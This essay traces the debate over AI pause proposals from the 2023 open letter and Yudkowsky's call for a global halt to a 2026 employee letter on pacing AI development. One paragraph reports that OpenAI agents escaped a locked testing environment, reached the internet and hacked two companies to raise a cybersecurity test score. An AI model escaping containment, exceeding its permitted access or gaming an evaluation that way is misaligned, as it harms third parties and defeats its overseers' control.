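Mowshowitz replied only to a tweet by Narayanan, and mostly mocked it. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor had made a much fuller case in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* pairs each fear in the letter with a harm that was already happening. They thought propagandists had more trouble distributing lies than writing them, and worried more about people trusting AI's plausible mistakes. The news site CNET, for example, had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and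 later found errors in 41. On jobs, they pointed to artists whose work companies had used without payment, and to workers who earned less than two dollars an hour filtering toxic material for ChatGPT. On loss of control, they were more concerned about hackers hijacking AI assistants. A pause in new training would not help with any of this, because existing models were causing it.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that containment suits nuclear weapons better than language models, which are far cheaper to build. A compressed version of Llama could already run on a 2020 laptop. Zvi agreed about Llama, and he too expected much of the danger to come from what people attached to existing models. But the institute wanted to pause only the largest training runs, which very few companies could afford. The containment argument is weaker for those runs, although Kapoor and Narayanan were right to add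 that costs were falling. They preferred rules on product safety and consumer protection, tailored to each use. Governments could adopt such rules with or without a pause, so the dispute was largely about which problems should get attention. Kapoor and Narayanan feared that talk of extinction would distract from present problems and give companies an excuse for secrecy. Zvi did not address the point about secrecy.

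Bender had said people could control ChatGPT by not setting it up as an easily accessible source of bad information. Zvi asked who the "magical 'us'" was that would turn it off. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* partly answers this. It attributes the harms to the people and corporations that deploy these systems, and says regulators should demand transparency and accountability and prevent exploitative labour practices. Bender's co-author Margaret Mitchell said more sharply in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

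Zvi was right that the institute had not won over these critics. But many of the signatories who spoke to Struckman and Kupiec also cared mainly about present harms. The peace offering worked better than he supposed with less famous computer scientists.

### Crying wolf

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on safety at OpenAI, feared that calling for a pause in 2023 was crying wolf. If nothing terrible happened, the public might ignore a later warning that mattered more. Zvi reported this objection in a sentence and did not reply to it. His view that coordination must start too early or it will start too late only partly answers it, because that view concerns the companies' ability to cooperate, not whether the public would heed a later warning.

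Zvi was more exposed to the objection about crying wolf than to most of the others, since he thought GPT-5 itself would probably not be dangerous. He said so openly and presented the pause as practice, which could reduce the risk. The institute's talk of an "out-of-control race" sounded much more like an alarm. In October, Karnofsky was still worried about this, and wrote in *We're not ready* that a pause might end because people had come to feel its advocates had cried wolf.

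## Did the letter ask for too little, or for the wrong thing?

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for far too little. By October 2025, Zvi thought the letter had done harm and that he had been wrong to welcome it.

### What Yudkowsky wanted instead

Yudkowsky leads research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has worked on aligning artificial general intelligence since 2001, according to TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He wrote in his TIME essay that he respected everyone who had signed the letter, and that a six-month moratorium would be better than none. But he thought the letter understated the danger. It discussed AI that could compete with humans, while he was worried about AI smarter than humans and thought a laboratory might cross critical lines on the way there without noticing.

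Yudkowsky expected that anyone who built an AI smarter than humans under present conditions would kill everyone on Earth. He argued that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people, and that an AI that did not care about them would use the atoms in their bodies for something else. He compared resisting it to a ten-year-old playing chess against the best chess program. He added that it could act outside computers, because laboratories already made proteins from DNA sequences that customers emailed them. But he gave little argument that an indifferent AI would want so much of the world that nothing was left for people, so his essay is unlikely to persuade a reader who doubts this.

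More than sixty years passed between the first proposals for AI and GPT-4, and Yudkowsky thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. That would be about thirty years, while the letter asked for six months. He also thought OpenAI's plan to have a future AI do the alignment research should make any sensible person panic, and he said DeepMind had no plan at all.

He wanted governments to:

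- halt all large training runs, everywhere and indefinitely, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces;
- shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips that developers use for training;
- cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, and lower the cap as training methods improve;
- track every GPU that manufacturers sell;
- be willing to bomb a data centre in a country outside the agreement, even at some risk of nuclear war.

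The falling cap deals with a weakness in the institute's proposal. Suppose that each year, better methods halve the computation needed to train a given model. After three years, a developer under a fixed cap could train a model that would once have needed eight times as much computation. By then, Yudkowsky's cap would have fallen to an eighth of its original level. But his cap would also apply to many more people, since smaller and smaller clusters would become illegal and governments would have to watch them all.

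Some readers accused him of proposing nuclear strikes. In notes he added over the next two days, he said he meant conventional strikes, which he thought a country should be willing to carry out even if the target had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. He wanted governments to announce this in advance, because he thought both world wars had started because it was unclear what would provoke a response. He accepted that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and that attacking a country that hadn't signed would be extraordinary. His precedent was Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

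### Zvi's reply

In his first post, Zvi said only that wanting a permanent rule so soon was "a not-insane position" and that Yudkowsky was at least open about it. He published a full answer in April.

Zvi thought Yudkowsky's proposal was the only sane one anyone had made, if you believed what Yudkowsky believed. Zvi shared most of his concerns but not his confidence. He thought there was a substantial chance of extinction, and much of his hope was that dangerous systems would be harder to build than people feared. He found it hard to imagine a good ending if somebody built them soon. He therefore strongly favoured slowing or stopping very large training runs, with international limits on their size. But he did not see this as humanity's only chance, and there was a limit to what he would sacrifice for it.

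This difference in confidence matters most when weighing the risk of war. Suppose a worldwide halt would cut the chance of extinction from 95% to 5% but carry a 5% risk of nuclear war. Almost anyone would accept that risk. If the halt would cut the chance of extinction only from 20% to 15%, because there were other ways to survive, the same risk of war would be much harder to justify. Neither man gave these figures, but they show how Zvi could agree with most of Yudkowsky's arguments and still stop short of his conclusion.

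Many of the loudest critics said Yudkowsky had called for violence. Zvi thought this was misleading, because a call for violence usually means urging someone to break the law, start a war or carry out a particular attack. Every law ultimately depends on armed police, and their willingness to shoot bank robbers is meant to deter people from robbing banks. Zvi urged his readers not to commit violence over AI. Yudkowsky drew the same line between lawful and unlawful force, though he also thought people who propose laws should admit that enforcing them can kill.

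The comparison with the police works well within a country, or among countries that have signed a treaty. It is weaker for a strike on a country that never agreed to the rule, because that country would reasonably regard the strike as an act of war. Zvi thought powerful nations could legitimately set and enforce rules to protect humanity, but the target would dispute that this makes such a strike lawful.

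He also now thought governments could enforce a lasting ban without creating a nightmare, and probably without bombing anything, but he did not explain why he had changed his mind since the first post. He was optimistic about China too, because he thought a deal would be in its interest. A reader who wrote as a Chinese citizen disagreed, saying that educated people in China did not take the danger seriously. The reader added that Beijing would see a treaty as an attempt to keep China behind, given the American ban on chip exports. Yudkowsky replied that nobody in America had cared three years earlier either.

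Zvi would have asked for the same international agreement but left out the two sentences that critics quoted most. He was not sure this would have been better, because a reporter had asked about Yudkowsky's essay at a White House briefing, and Zvi could not tell how much of that attention was due to its bluntness.

### The statements he signed

In May 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zvi signed it. So did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, none of whom had signed the pause letter. The statement was much easier for them to sign because it did not ask them to stop anything.

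The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. Zvi signed this too, and explained why in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025). By then the statement had 32,214 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

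The conditions are at least as strict as the burden of proof that Zvi had disliked in the pause letter. But they apply only to systems that might plausibly be superintelligent, and the institute openly called the measure a prohibition, as he had wanted in 2023. He argued that if the measure's loudest opponents were right that superintelligence was at least several years away, it would hardly affect AI development in that time.

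Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, called the statement counterproductive. He thought that stopping superintelligence would take a global organisation with essentially unchecked power, and he did not see how existing research could continue under a rule of "until proven safe". Zvi replied that those were not the only choices, and that people could establish common knowledge of their opposition before they agreed on a mechanism. He also doubted that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for an acceptable risk. His reply does not fully answer Ball's objection about research, since somebody would still have to decide which experiments came too close to superintelligence.

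### "I was wrong"

In the same post, Zvi withdrew his earlier approval of the pause letter. He recalled that he had called it deeply flawed and declined to sign it, but had been happy that it existed. "This was a mistake," he wrote. "I was wrong." He remembered being more critical than he was in 2023, when he judged the letter favourably despite listing its flaws and did not say that he had declined to sign.

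He gave two reasons. The pause letter had weakened the effect of the extinction statement, which he thought was much better. And for years people had used the letter to attack anyone who worried about advanced AI, claiming they must have wanted a pause in 2023 or must want one now. He said this was usually untrue.

There is little evidence for the first reason. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei still signed the extinction statement when it came out two months after the pause letter, and CNN put it on its front page. Zvi noted that week that when a reporter raised the subject at the White House, nobody laughed, whereas people had laughed in March. The critics he quoted mostly said that the executives were advertising their products, seeking rules that would hurt competitors or distracting people from present harms. They could have said all of that without the pause letter. The letter may still have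 reduced support for the statement somewhat, but Max Tegmark thought it had helped by making it safer to discuss slowing down.

The second reason is more plausible, although Zvi named nobody who had used the letter this way. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the superintelligence statement a "Stop AI" letter, which is the kind of confusion Zvi meant. But Krishnan could have made that mistake without the pause letter. Critics of Yudkowsky's essay had misrepresented his willingness to risk nuclear war as a wish to start one. If opponents exaggerate every proposal, it is hard to blame the pause letter when they exaggerate later ones.

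The accusation was also partly true of Zvi. He had hoped for a pause in March 2023, and in April he said that halting larger training runs was the obvious thing for a sane civilisation to do if it saw a substantial chance that carrying on would kill everyone. Many signatories of the pause letter had other motives, but critics who assumed in 2023 that people worried about AI wanted a pause were often right. Zvi's complaint is stronger for later years, when he and others wanted preparations and not an immediate stop. It is close to Leopold Aschenbrenner's warning about crying wolf.

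### The pacing letter

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and reached the internet. The agents then hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. Altman said OpenAI had paused its training in response.

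A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately setting the pace of AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

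The number of signatories grew after launch. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list from launch day with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Zvi counted 1,224 the next day, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gave 1,324 on 2 August. According to Fortune (2026), they included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. A tally that Zvi reproduced, based on rough staff numbers from LinkedIn, estimated that about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed.

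In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), Zvi endorsed the letter and called it the most important in years. He praised its organisers for separating preparation from action, so people could sign without believing it was time to slow down. He also liked the word "pace", which avoided the older arguments about pauses and shutdowns. And he approved of the organisers not spelling out the danger in full, since people with different fears could then support the same request.

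He had objected to the mixture of risks in the pause letter, but he now thought some ambiguity was worth it. The two cases aren't quite the same, because the pause letter's mixture had led to a burden of proof he disliked. The employees' request for tools made sense whether a signatory feared extinction or cyberattacks.

The wording does support his view that the word "pause" had become a liability. Ball, who had opposed the superintelligence statement nine months earlier and now worked at OpenAI, signed. Another OpenAI employee called it the first letter of its kind that seemed reasonable. But both may have disliked the idea of stopping itself, whatever the institute had written in 2023. Alarm about the hack probably also helped win their support.

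Nate Soares, who had signed the pause letter, thought the employees were "softpedaling". Their opening said that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this was not guaranteed. Soares pointed out that some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation between 2% and 20% while others put it above 90%, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed like this about its safety. He also thought security measures and oversight would be useless once AI was rapidly improving itself. He would have written that society might need the option to stop before automated research accelerated out of control.

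Zvi agreed with that sentence and was sad that the organisers had not used it, but he thought the word "stop" would have put off too many signatories. He also thought security and oversight were necessary, even if they were not enough, and that people could work out what else was needed later. Soares has the stronger argument about candour. Zvi's answer is about the purpose of a letter, and a plainer letter that few employees signed would have given the government much less evidence of what the industry believed.

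Despite his enthusiasm, Zvi did not call for a general pause. He wrote that until the hack he would have opposed forcing every company to slow down, because he thought it premature and the tools for it poor. He would have made individual companies stop training if they could not pass safety requirements. After the hack, he thought OpenAI might need to halt to fix severe problems, and that Anthropic and others should check whether they needed to do the same. He described the world as "at or nearing a critical point".

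Zvi discussed the need to pace development in an August interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, and kept returning to the subject that autumn. In September, the industry was openly split over a coordinated slowdown (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). That month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced an outright ban on superintelligence. Zvi wrote that it no longer seemed so crazy to think such a ban might pass.

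At the end of November, Amodei proposed a law with outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed that such a law should be a minimum that states could exceed, and that America was far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions. But he called Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate" and did not think that setting a good example justified the company's race towards superintelligence.

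Amodei still considered a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the companies should pause AI research as soon as possible while governments tried to negotiate with China. He thought safety would require many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead would allow. That is closer to Yudkowsky's position in 2023 than to the six-month pause the institute had wanted.

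### Was 2023 too early?

In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander recalled that some people in 2023 had wanted to save a pause until near the end, when AI would be good enough to help with alignment research and even six months would buy a lot of time. He thought this opinion had "aged well" and that the moment they had imagined had arrived.

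If he is right, a pause in 2023 would have come too early to help research much. That does not refute Zvi's case, which rested on the practice in cooperating that a pause would give. Alexander also thought a slowdown would take so long to arrange that anyone who waited for the perfect moment to start would miss it, much as Zvi had argued in 2023.

Yudkowsky would not accept Alexander's reason for waiting. A later pause is worth more only if people can trust AI to help make its successors safe, and Yudkowsky had said that plan should make people panic. If he is right, developers needed to stop in 2023 and stay stopped, and waiting for better AI made things worse.

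If Alexander is right, the best use of 2023 would have been to work out how companies and countries could check on one another, so that a pause could begin when it would do the most good. Three years later, the employees were asking the government to help build the tools for those checks.
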